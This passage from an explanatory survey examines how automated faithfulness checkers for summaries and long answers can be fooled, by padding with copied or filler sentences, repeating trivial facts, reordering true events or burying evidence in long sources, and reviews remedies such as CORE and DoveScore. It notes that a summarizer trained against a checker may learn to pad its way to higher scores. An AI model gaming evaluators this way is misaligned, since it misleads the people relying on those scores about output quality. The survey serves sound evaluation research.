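Reaching a pass mark t takes at least m(t − s)/(p − t) extra sentences. The library summary needs one extra sentence to reach a pass mark of 0.7 and seven to reach 0.9, so a stricter pass mark makes padding more conspicuous but doesn't prevent it.

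The copied sentence could even be "The library will cost $12 million". The summary would then give two different costs, but its score would still rise from 0.625 to 0.74, because the checker compares claims only with the source, not with each other.

Averaging is still common. *PrefixNLI*, from November 2025, measures a summary's faithfulness as the share of its sentences that the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck accepts. By that measure, the two copied sentences would raise the library summary's score from 50 to 75 percent.

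### Alternatives to the plain average

Two other rules are to score a text by its worst claim, or to give important claims more weight. This is how they would treat the padded library summary, if the copied sentences count a fifth as much as the original claims:

| Rule | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Worst claim | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average weighted by importance | 0.63 | 0.68 |

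Scoring a text by its worst claim stops padding from raising the score, but it also means that a single mistake by the checker can fail a faithful text. If the checker wrongly fails a share ε of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent, a faithful text of n sentences passes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Zhang and colleagues used five language models to judge single sentences, and the best one disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 14 percent of them. With ε = 0.1, a faithful summary of three sentences would pass 73 percent of the time, and one of eight sentences 43 percent of the time. A faithful text split into 30 atomic facts would pass only 4 percent of the time.

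The checker *FIZZ* (2024) scores a text by its lowest-scoring atomic fact. If no single source sentence clearly supports a fact, it checks the fact against up to three neighbouring source sentences together and keeps the highest score. This should raise the scores of some supported facts whose evidence spans several sentences, but it also gives false facts more chances to pass.

The worst-claim rule also encourages very short texts, because an extra sentence can lower the score but never raise it. Min and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with FActScore, which can favour a model that states fewer facts.

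Benchmark results give developers little reason to switch to the worst-claim rule. Laban and colleagues also tried scoring a text by its *best* claim, a rule that a single copied sentence would satisfy. It reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent for the worst claim. The benchmark contains many one-sentence summaries, for which all these rules give the same score, and the longer summaries had not been deliberately padded. Lenient human labels also make a strict rule look less accurate. On one of Zhang and colleagues' four benchmarks, 40 percent of the summaries labelled "faithful" contained a sentence that all five language models rejected, compared with between 2 and 14 percent on the other three.

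Weighting claims by importance is a compromise, and how well it works depends on the weights. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each and then falsify the most important fact in each answer. One falsified answer about Geronimo's tribe called him a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. For questions with a single right answer, falsifying it lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6 to 76.6 percent, because the key fact was one of about 22 claims. The falsified answers scored around 60 percent over the first few claims, and the score rose as true background details followed. The background details in ordinary long answers therefore act as padding even when no one is trying to fool the checker.

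Wanner and colleagues then had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question. When they counted only the vital claims, about four per answer, the score fell from 72.8 to 48.7 percent. A stricter rule that flags an answer if any vital claim is unsupported caught 89.5 percent of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45.0 percent of the unaltered ones. Some of those flags may be correct, since GPT-4o makes mistakes of its own and nobody checked the unaltered answers.

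The method works less well for open-ended requests, such as asking for a biography. On these requests, GPT-4o labelled 11 of about 29 claims as vital, and the strict rule flagged 73.8 percent of the falsified answers and 52.7 percent of the unaltered ones. A summary is probably more like the open-ended case, because there is no question by which to judge which of its facts matters most.

Wanner and colleagues concede that it isn't clear where the weights should come from. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a fact more weight the more often several strong language models mention it in their answers. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. It also measures recall, the share of important facts that an answer covers.

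Measuring recall would expose a text padded with trivia, since trivia cover nothing important. It doesn't help against sentences copied from the source, which can raise both recall and the share of supported claims. Longer texts also have an advantage on recall. In one of Jafari and colleagues' three sets of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims per reference fact, far more than the other five models, and had the highest recall (44.4 percent) but the lowest share of supported claims (28.6 percent).

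### Filler phrases

The copied sentences in the library example are at least true statements about the library. Ramprasad and Wallace found that phrases with no factual content can work too. For each of their six checkers, they took the top-scoring fifth of summaries and looked for two-word sequences that were unusually characteristic of them. The 100 strongest sequences over all checkers included "the document" and "document discusses". Ramprasad and Wallace used these to make two fillers:

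- the sentence fragment "The document discusses";
- an assertion such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses", worded slightly differently for each checker.

SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored fillers submitted alone, as if each were the whole summary, more than 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Appending a filler to a real summary raised these checkers' scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a summary's errors did. These gains were often larger than the score difference between summaries from large models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, and those from much smaller ones, such as Llama-7B and BART. A weak summarizer could therefore overtake a strong one on a leaderboard by ending every summary with the same empty sentence. The fillers barely changed scores from ChatGPT-DA, which prompts a GPT-4 model for one score for the whole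 summary.

The checker gives an empty phrase a high score, and the average then lets this score make up for a low one. Ramprasad and Wallace print four hand-picked examples that help separate these two faults. The last column is the plain average of the two separate scores.

| Checker | Original claim | Filler alone | Claim with filler | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
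| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The "Filler alone" column shows the learned fault. In MiniCheck's example, the source text is about water, and the claim is that water has a "structural memory". The filler, "The document discusses", is an incomplete sentence with no information about water, yet MiniCheck gives it 0.98. Perhaps such phrases occurred mostly in supported texts during training. Averaging the filler's 0.98 with the claim's original 0.005 gives 0.49, which accounts for MiniCheck's entire rise. Averaging also fully accounts for UniEval's rise. A second copy of the filler would raise MiniCheck's score for the padded claim to 0.66, well above its usual pass mark of 0.5.

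AlignScore and SummaC scores rose more than averaging can explain. The sentence splitter may have left the claim and the filler in one sentence. The filler would then have raised the model's estimate for the unsupported claim itself, which is a worse failure than diluting the claim's effect on the average.

Adding sentences copied from the source can raise a summary's score even if the checker has no learned fault. Ramprasad and Wallace had a GPT-4 model pick the source sentence least relevant to a faulty summary and add it to the summary. Apart from QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, the checkers often raised the score as much as they did for a real correction, or more. The checkers were right about the added sentence, because the source supports it. Ramprasad and Wallace accept this but argue that the padded summary shouldn't outscore the corrected one, because its error is still there. The fault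 lies entirely in how the scores are aggregated, so a more accurate NLI model would not fix it.

Padding helps more when the starting score is low. Adding a sentence that scores p to m sentences with average score s raises the average by (p − s)/(m + 1), which is small if s is already high. This may be why the same edit raised SummaC's low scores for Mujahid and colleagues' legal summaries but not MiniCheck's high one. MiniCheck's score fell slightly, which is odd because a copied sentence should score close to 1. The summaries were already faithful, so the results show that padding can change a score in long texts, but not that it makes the checker miss errors.

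Summarizers do produce text like these fillers. Many news summaries consist of copied source sentences, and "the document discusses" came from real summaries that scored well; language models often begin a summary this way. The objection that the fillers are "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything the checkers were trained for, and that any model can fail on strange input, therefore has some force against the bare fragment but none against copied sentences. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these checkers as working for arbitrary pairs of texts, which leaves it unclear what an in-distribution input would be. A text generator trained to raise a checker's score may also learn to pad without anyone intending it.

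### Repeated and trivial facts

FActScore is also an average, so it has the same weakness. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists equal weighting of atomic facts among the method's basic assumptions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score. If five of a biography's ten facts are supported, padding it with ten such repetitions raises its score from 50 to 75 percent.

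To see how far this can go, Jiang and colleagues trained two language models to write bad biographies. One version of each model stated only trivial facts, and the other repeated the facts most likely to be true. CORE is their remedy, a filter that selects which claims FActScore will check. It works as follows:

1. An NLI model compares the claims with each other. If one entails another, CORE keeps at most one of them.
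2. The user, or a language model, lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". CORE drops every claim that such a statement entails.
3. Each remaining claim c gets the weight −log P(c), where P(c) is the probability of the claim given the most helpful of those general statements. A claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 weighs 3.
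4. An optimization program selects the set of claims with the largest total weight. At least a fixed share of them must follow from the passage they came from, because splitting a text into claims can itself introduce errors.

FActScore then checks only the selected claims. The results for biographies, in percent, are:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
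| Mistral-7B, trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2, released in 2019, has far less factual knowledge than Mistral-7B, but when it stated trivialities, its biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal ones. Repetition raised its score less, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it. With CORE, none of the trivial or repetitive biographies scored higher than the normal ones.

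The weights also stop a model from hedging by listing every possibility. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting it into two claims would give it a score of 50%, since one of them must be true. The combined claim is much less probable than its parts, so it outweighs them and CORE selects it instead. The text then scores zero because the combined claim is false.

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported facts in normal biographies, then added sentences from the models they had trained to pad. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened with CORE.

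CORE also lowers the scores of some answers that aren't padded. It made little difference to normal biographies, but normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4 to 71.3 percent on SAFE, a metric similar to FActScore that uses web searches. Part of that fall may be justified, if easy facts had inflated the original score. Without CORE, trivial answers to the medical questions scored 83.6 percent, almost the same as normal ones, so padding was much less of a problem there than in the biographies.

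A more important limit is that CORE targets obvious or repeated claims. In the library example, the sentences about the builders and the vote are specific, and no other claim entails them, so CORE would keep both and the padded summary would still score 0.80. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE won't stop every way of inflating a score.

### True statements in a false order

A checker that never compares claims can also miss errors in how they relate to each other. Suppose the library story says the council approved the library in May and a building firm donated to Mayor Adams's campaign in June. A summary that leaves out the dates could read: "A building firm donated to Mayor Adams's campaign. The council approved a new library." The source supports both sentences, but together they suggest that the firm bought the approval.

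In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test set of such texts and called it MontageLie, after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to create new meaning. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and later goes out with John. The reordered version puts the outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

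The set has 1,303 items, about half from television transcripts and half from books, each with a faithful summary. The sources average 4,200 words and the summaries 260. For each summary, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text one event at a time. At each step, Zheng and colleagues told it that the new event had happened after everything written so far, but banned linking phrases such as "next" or "following that". They used this slow method because the model often failed to keep to the false order when given the whole list at once.

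They measured the degree of shuffling by counting inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong order. For n events,

shuffle degree = number of inversions / [n(n − 1)/2]

The denominator is the number of pairs, so the result is 0 for the original order and 1 for a complete reversal. If events A, B, C and D become B, A, D, C, two of the six pairs are inverted, and the degree is 0.33. Each summary has four reordered versions, and a smaller degree should make the change harder to notice:

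| Level | Shuffle degree | Inverted pairs, if there are ten events |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 36–40 of 45 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 25–29 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 14–18 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 3–6 |

Two annotators, one of them an author, inspected 200 of the reordered texts. They found that the meaning had changed in 96 to 100 percent, depending on the level, and that the events were intact in 98 to 100 percent.

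The table gives the ROC AUC of some of the checkers in percent, where 50 is chance:

| Checker | Easy | Extreme | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| SummaC, trained layer | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, as judge | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters, as judge | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
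| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |

FActScore's result follows from its formula. If v(c) is the verdict on claim c, then

score = [v(c₁) + v(c₂) + … + v(cₘ)]/m

A checker that judges each claim separately and adds up the verdicts gives the same score to a text and a reordered version containing the same claims. If every faithful summary is paired with such a version, the AUC is exactly 50 percent, however accurate the individual verdicts are. The worst-claim rule and fixed importance weights also ignore order, so these defences against padding don't help against reordering.

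AlignScore and SummaC also average over sentences, yet they score about 6 points above chance, probably because of differences in wording. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the reordered texts, so their sentences differ slightly from the originals. If these checkers were detecting the order, they should do better on the easy texts than on the extreme ones, as the three LLM judges do, but their results hardly change between levels. ROUGE-L, which only compares words, shows the same flat pattern.

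The LLM judges read the whole text at once and can take order into account, but even the best does poorly. This may be partly because the prompt defined a consistent text as one that contains only statements the source entails. Taken literally, that definition allows reordered text. The AUC also compares summaries of different sources, so it can be low even for a judge that usually scores the correct version of each summary higher.

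### Scoring the order of events

A checker that scores claims independently can still test the order of events if that order is itself one of the claims, such as "the donation came before the approval". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a prompt that lists the relationships in a sentence, including time and cause, before splitting it into claims. This should preserve an explicit "after" or "because", but it would do little for MontageLie, which deliberately avoids linking words and conveys the false order through the sequence of sentences.

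Zheng and colleagues therefore score the order separately. Their checker, DoveScore, uses GPT-4o-mini for three jobs. It first splits the text into events and descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", that don't belong to any point in time. It then checks each one against the source. Finally, it sorts the supported events twice, once into the order in which they happen according to the source and once according to the text. The order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. The whole formula is

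DoveScore = α · (share of events supported) · (order score) + (1 − α) · (share of descriptive facts supported)

where α is the share of events among all the facts. Take a text with eight events and two descriptive facts, all supported, in which half of the 28 pairs of events are in the wrong order. FActScore would give it 1.0, and DoveScore gives 0.8 · 1 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.6.

DoveScore's average AUC on MontageLie is 65.3 percent. That is almost 15 points above FActScore with the same language model and almost 9 above AlignScore, but only 1 point above using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to rate the whole text. On the extreme level, DoveScore gets 57.9 percent, slightly less than the two best judges. Its main advantage over a judge is that it shows which facts or events caused a low score.

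The formula partly explains the weak result on subtle changes, because the order score is an average over pairs of events. If only one of the 28 pairs is inverted, DoveScore falls from 1.0 to 0.97, even if the order of those two events determines who was to blame. Adding more events in the right order would dilute the inversion further, just as padding dilutes a false claim.

This can't explain DoveScore's AUC of only 69.1 percent at the easy level. A perfect sorter would give the faithful summaries there an order score of 1 and the reordered ones at most 0.2, so GPT-4o-mini must often get the order wrong. Zheng and colleagues also say the sorting step needs the most work.

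*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why sorting is hard to repair. It tested whether newer models could tell how pairs of events in a story relate in time. In principle, a program could correct some wrong answers by logic, such as by inferring that A came before C if A came before B and B before C. But when the events were at least two sentences apart, at most 4.4 percent of the models' errors could be corrected this way, because the models had rarely given the other right answers needed. They mostly failed to identify the relations from the text, and their mistakes came in clusters, so a logical clean-up after sorting would fix little.

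All the models tested on MontageLie are old by now, and published scores for newer ones are hard to find. Larger models will probably do better, since the Qwen3 judges improved steadily from 50.9 percent with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5 percent with 32 billion. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026) had a language model decide whether documents matched a timeline of about six statements, with instructions that made order part of the decision. The model rejected some documents that supported every statement but in a different order. When the researchers altered one statement in each of 25 timelines, the model reversed its verdict in 86 percent of cases. This is a search task and the test is small, but it suggests that a model can take order into account if the prompt asks for it. A fair retest of LLM judges on MontageLie would include such an instruction.

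### When a new order is an error

Whether a reordered text is unsupported depends on what readers infer from its order. News articles often begin with the outcome and explain the background later, and readers don't conclude that the outcome happened first. Even in a plain story, some events are unrelated, so swapping them changes nothing important.

Zheng and colleagues partly account for this by also having GPT-4o-mini retell each faithful summary in a different narrative style, for example with a flashback, and counting these versions as faithful. The order of the sentences changes, but phrases such as "earlier that morning" keep the order of events clear. DoveScore can handle such a text in principle, because it sorts events by when they happened rather than where they appear. Zheng and colleagues report that existing checkers scored the retold summaries much like the originals and regard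 this as a strength, but a checker that hardly responds to order would be expected to produce the same result.

Ramprasad and Wallace's harmless rewrites include one that shuffles a summary's sentences, with an instruction to keep the meaning. MontageLie treats nearly the same operation as an error. A checker that lowered its score for every change of order would therefore do well on MontageLie and badly on the harmless rewrites, and one that ignored order would do the reverse.

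The two tests are compatible if the correct verdict depends on what a reader would infer. Most readers of the summary about the donation would infer that the money came first, which the source contradicts. If the summary had kept "in June" and "in May", the same sentence order would be faithful, though perhaps still unfair to the mayor. MontageLie's annotators used a similar but not identical standard, judging whether a reordered text meant something different from the original summary. A swap between two separate storylines in a television recap could change the implied timing without misleading anyone about what happened or why. Such swaps are most likely to affect results at the extreme level, where only a few pairs of events are out of order, so some of the checkers' apparent failures there may be reasonable verdicts.

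## Long and distracting source texts

All the edits described so far change the text that a checker judges. A test can also keep the claim fixed and change the source. Adding pages to the library story usually doesn't affect whether it supports the claim that the library will cost $12 million, so the verdict should stay the same. There are four main reasons why it might change:

| Problem | Example | Likely error |
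|---|---|---|
| An input limit cuts off the evidence | The cost is on page 40, but the checker reads only ten pages | Rejecting "$12 million", or accepting "$21 million" because nothing visible contradicts it |
| Chunking separates pieces of evidence | One chunk introduces the library and the next begins "It will cost $12 million" | Rejecting "$12 million" |
| A passage nearly matches the claim | "The new swimming pool will cost $21 million" | Accepting "$21 million" |
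| Irrelevant text surrounds the evidence | Forty pages of council minutes | Either error |

### Evidence beyond the input limit

BERT and many of its successors can read only about 512 tokens at once, which is less than a page of print. The simplest way to handle a longer source is to drop the rest. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, measured how much this hurts performance by giving one NLI model different amounts of the source for 2,000 summaries from HaluEval, a benchmark in which ChatGPT wrote the unfaithful summaries. Half of the sources are longer than 3,458 characters.

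| Source text the model received | ROC AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| 400 characters | 50.7 |
| 800 characters | 56.7 |
| 1,600 characters | 62.9 |
| 3,200 characters | 57.7 |
| Whole source, in chunks of 800 characters | 68.3 |

With only 400 characters of source text, the model did no better than chance. More text helped until the input exceeded the model's configured length. At 3,200 characters, the typical source took up 629 tokens. The model could still process this, but it performed worse. Splitting the source into chunks avoids the limit but took about twenty times as many model runs. Some of the gain in the last row may come from splitting the summaries into sentences, which Faujdar and Kadvani also did there.

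Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, found a similar limitation four years earlier. They trained an NLI model on five datasets whose average source length ranges from 17 to 80 tokens. For short claims, the model still worked well on much longer sources, but its performance dropped sharply near the input limit. On sources of more than 512 tokens, its F1 score was 0.21 when it read the source in one piece and 0.41 when it compared the claim with one sentence at a time.

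Newer checkers accept longer inputs, but documents such as contracts can exceed their limits too. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared a detector that reads up to 8,000 tokens with their own, which reads up to 32,000. Both mark the unsupported words in a response. The test set has 337 responses about documents averaging 17,500 tokens, and a language model had inserted errors into half of the responses. The 8,000-token limit truncated 95 percent of the samples, and the detector with that limit found 6 percent of the errors, while the 32,000-token detector found 55 percent. On short documents, an 8,000-token detector did slightly better than theirs, so general quality probably doesn't explain the gap on long ones.

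Surprisingly, truncation led to missed errors rather than false alarms. A strict checker should find more of the response unsupported when evidence is missing. The detector may have learned to flag mainly words that conflict with the source text it receives. Another possibility is that the program cut the end of the whole input rather than the end of the source. Because the response comes last, this would have removed it as well, leaving nothing to flag.

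### Evidence split across chunks

Laban and colleagues' comparison of document-level and sentence-level NLI is the classic argument for chunking. Their early trials had failed on documents of 50 or more sentences. One part of the later comparison comes close to keeping the claim fixed, because it always judges one summary sentence at a time and changes only the size of the source chunks. Laban and colleagues got these balanced accuracies, in percent:

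| Size of source chunk | NLI model trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraph | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| One sentence | 70.3 | 72.1 |

The first model needed short chunks, but the second did slightly better with the whole source, so splitting may do only harm when a model can pick out the relevant part of a text. Pairs of sentences also worked a little better than single sentences for both models, perhaps because some evidence crosses a sentence boundary, though differences of a point or less could be chance. The sources in this benchmark average only about 680 tokens, so the table doesn't show how best to handle a 40-page report.

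A checker's accuracy can also depend on where the source is split. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on eight human-labelled datasets of long sources. Its balanced accuracy averaged 59.6 percent with its usual fixed-length chunks and 63.3 percent when they split the sources at natural boundaries, such as those between articles or between sections of a paper. Some of the datasets have only 40 summaries, so the exact gain is uncertain.

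### Wider windows and higher scores

Mujahid and colleagues, whose seven rewrites of summaries appeared earlier, also varied how much of the source each checker saw. For every summary sentence, their program finds the most similar source sentences and adds w neighbouring sentences on each side. The checker scores the summary sentence against each of these passages, and the program combines the scores in the usual way, by maximum and then average. With w = 0, 1 and 2, a passage has up to one, three and five sentences. Mujahid and colleagues report these average scores:

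| Checker | Legal, 1 sentence | Legal, 3 sentences | Legal, 5 sentences | Scientific, 1 sentence | Scientific, 5 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| SummaC, maximum | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SummaC, trained layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

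On the legal texts, AlignScore rose by 0.28 while SummaC barely moved, probably because SummaC splits each passage back into single sentences. A wider window gives it more sentences to choose from, but it still can't combine two of them. AlignScore uses larger chunks, so it can usually process a five-sentence passage as a whole.

The higher scores don't show that AlignScore became more accurate, because these summaries have no human labels. If the summaries are all faithful, the higher scores are closer to correct. But a useful checker must also give unfaithful summaries low scores, and the experiment includes none known to be unfaithful. Suppose widening the window also raised AlignScore's average for unfaithful summaries from 0.10 to 0.50. The gap between faithful and unfaithful summaries would then shrink from 0.26 to 0.14, and AlignScore would be worse at telling them apart.

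This could happen, since a longer passage shares more words with any claim, true or false. Laban and colleagues' example supports this, as an NLI model accepted a faulty summary when it read the whole source at once. But in Faujdar and Kadvani's data, which do have labels, more source text improved the ROC AUC up to the input limit. Repeating the experiment with one error added to each legal summary would show which effect is stronger for AlignScore.

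The same problem affects Mujahid and colleagues' experiment on information density, which they define as a summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences in the source. A high value is meant to identify general statements that condense many parts of the source. On the legal texts, the checkers' scores fell as density rose, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore. The trend was similar but weaker on the science-fiction stories. On the scientific texts, many checkers gave denser sentences higher scores, perhaps because several papers repeated the same statement.

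Mujahid and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a loss of reliability. That is plausible for checkers that look for support in one short passage, but general statements may also be wrong more often, and then lower scores would be correct. The density measure is also crude, because a sentence such as "The court considered the applicant's complaint" resembles much of a judgment even though a single source sentence could confirm it.

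### The cost of taking the best chunk

Judging a claim by its best chunk makes sense, because a true claim needs only one supporting passage, but it also gives a false claim more chances to pass as the source gets longer. Suppose the NLI model wrongly finds support for a false claim in an irrelevant chunk with probability q. If its mistakes on different chunks are independent, the probability that at least one of n chunks lets the claim through is

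P(false acceptance) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the model wrongly finds support for a claim in 2 percent of irrelevant chunks (q = 2 percent), the chance of a false acceptance is 18 percent with ten chunks, about 64 percent with fifty (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and 98 percent with two hundred. To keep false acceptances at 5 percent with fifty chunks, the model could be wrong about only one irrelevant chunk in a thousand.

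Errors on different chunks are not fully independent, because the chunks come from one source, often mention the same people and events, and are compared with the same claim. A claim that fools the model on one chunk is therefore more likely to fool it on another. Suppose that one false claim in ten has a 20 percent chance of passing on each chunk, while the other nine never pass. The average error rate per chunk is still 2 percent. But with fifty chunks, nearly all the claims that can pass will do so at least once, so the false-acceptance rate is about 10 percent, compared with 64 percent if errors were independent.

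The error rate also varies between chunks. A checker is unlikely to treat a paragraph about parking as support for a claim about the library's cost, but it might make that error with a paragraph about the cost of the swimming pool. The number of misleading passages therefore probably matters more than the total length.

Whatever the true rate, an extra chunk can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a pass mark chosen on short news articles may be too lenient for long reports.

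In practice, taking the maximum still works better than taking the mean or the minimum. When Wan and colleagues combined MiniCheck's verdicts on the separate documents or sections of a source, the maximum gave a balanced accuracy of 63.3 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for the mean and 56.5 percent for the minimum. The mean and the minimum penalize a claim for every document that doesn't mention it. But most of these sources had between 3 and 15 parts, too few for the errors to build up as they would over hundreds of chunks.

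Taking the maximum also hides conflicts within the source. If the library story first says planners expected a cost of $21 million and later says the council reduced it to $12 million, the earlier sentence might support the false claim well enough for it to pass, and the later one can't lower the score. Schuster and colleagues tested a remedy on contracts averaging 80 sentences. Their program picks the sentences that most strongly support the claim and those that most strongly contradict it, then gives them to the NLI model together. With five of each, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.40 for contradicted claims and from 0.57 to 0.65 for supported claims. A version of the model trained on contracts gained almost nothing, so the remedy mainly helps a model that hasn't been trained on the type of text it is checking.

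### Near-miss passages

Testing language systems with distracting sentences goes back to Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They studied models that answer a question by copying words from a paragraph. To each paragraph they added a sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they made the sentence as follows:

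1. A program changes key words, so that ABC becomes NBC and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a false answer of a suitable type, here "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules turn the question and answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Online workers correct the grammar, and others remove any sentence that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

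The main test tried up to five versions of the sentence on each model and kept the one that lowered its score the most. The average F1 score of sixteen models, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With one randomly chosen version, the average was about 47, so most of the drop doesn't depend on searching for the worst sentence. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random version and to 79.5 with the worst one. Some of the larger fall is an artefact, because people who answer five versions have five chances to make an unrelated mistake.

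Jia and Liang called this weakness "overstability", in which a model does not react to a small wording change that alters the meaning. Their test applies almost directly to question-answering checkers such as QuestEval. If such a checker answers a question about the library's cost with the price of the swimming pool, it will score the true claim too low and the false one too high. An NLI-based checker could make a similar mistake by giving the matching price more weight than the wrong building.

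Language models can still have trouble answering questions when they are given texts that look relevant but are not. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added different distractors to eleven sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents and to 48.0 with "hard negatives", texts chosen to be misleading. Hard negatives cut the score from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions that require combining several documents, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on another question-answering set.

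There is little direct evidence on consistency checkers because few tests, even from 2025 and 2026, insert a near-miss into the source and compare the checker's verdicts before and after. The tests by Ramprasad and Wallace and by Mujahid and colleagues that add a source sentence to the *summary* don't provide this evidence, because they exploit averaging and leave the source unchanged. A suitable test could add the swimming pool sentence to the library story and record the scores for both "$12 million" and "$21 million". Without the true claim, the test would miss cases where the distractor makes the checker wrongly reject it.

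In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a checker compared single claims with five short passages from heart-disease guidelines. Only 45 to 51 percent of the claims it flagged were real errors. One difficulty was deciding whether a passage applied to the same patients as the claim. A recommendation for another group of patients can look like a contradiction, which leads the checker to reject a correct claim. Differences in units and wording, and errors in splitting answers into claims, also made the task hard, so passages about other patients probably explain only some of the false alarms.

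One option is to check relevance separately. *MisleadQA* (2026) prompts a model to judge only whether a passage concerns the same entity, time and place as a question, regardless of whether the passage is correct. A consistency checker could similarly check whether a passage is about the library before comparing any prices.

### Irrelevant text around the evidence

Benchmarks with long sources don't necessarily isolate the effect of source length. The sources in *LongNovel* (2026) range from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, but the target length of the summaries also grows, from 900 to 1,500 words. A checker may therefore do worse on the longest novels because their summaries are longer.

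In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) kept each claim and its evidence fixed. They placed the evidence at eleven positions in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, with total lengths of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Five open language models then judged whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim. The table shows accuracy for three of the models on 4,000 claims from the FEVEROUS dataset, where guessing would score 50 percent. The last three columns give the worst result over the four lengths.

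| Model | Claim only | Claim and evidence | Evidence at start of filler | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 62 | 82 | 69 | 52 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 62 | 82 | 83 | 71 | 79 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 64 | 82 | 80 | 76 | 70 |

The Qwen2.5 model did worse with the evidence in the middle of 16,000 tokens than with no evidence. The text about llamas hid the evidence and apparently also made the model worse at judging from memory. The larger models did better. Length alone doesn't explain their errors, since the Qwen3 model had its worst results at 4,000 tokens and scored 83 percent with the evidence in the middle of 16,000.

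This is the closest recent test of how irrelevant text affects a language model used as a checker, but it has two main limits. The models already knew some of the facts, so their accuracy doesn't measure only how well they read the source. Text about llamas is also easy to recognize as irrelevant, whereas the other pages of a real report mention many of the same names and dates as the evidence.

Wan and colleagues used real sources and changed only the order of their parts. With GPT-4o as the judge, balanced accuracy changed most on a dataset of news article sets with no natural order, rising from 52.2 percent in the original order to 60.0 percent with the most relevant article first. That dataset has only 90 summaries, so a few changed verdicts could account for much of the difference. On average over five datasets, accuracy changed most when the most relevant part was in the middle, but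 the best position varied by dataset.

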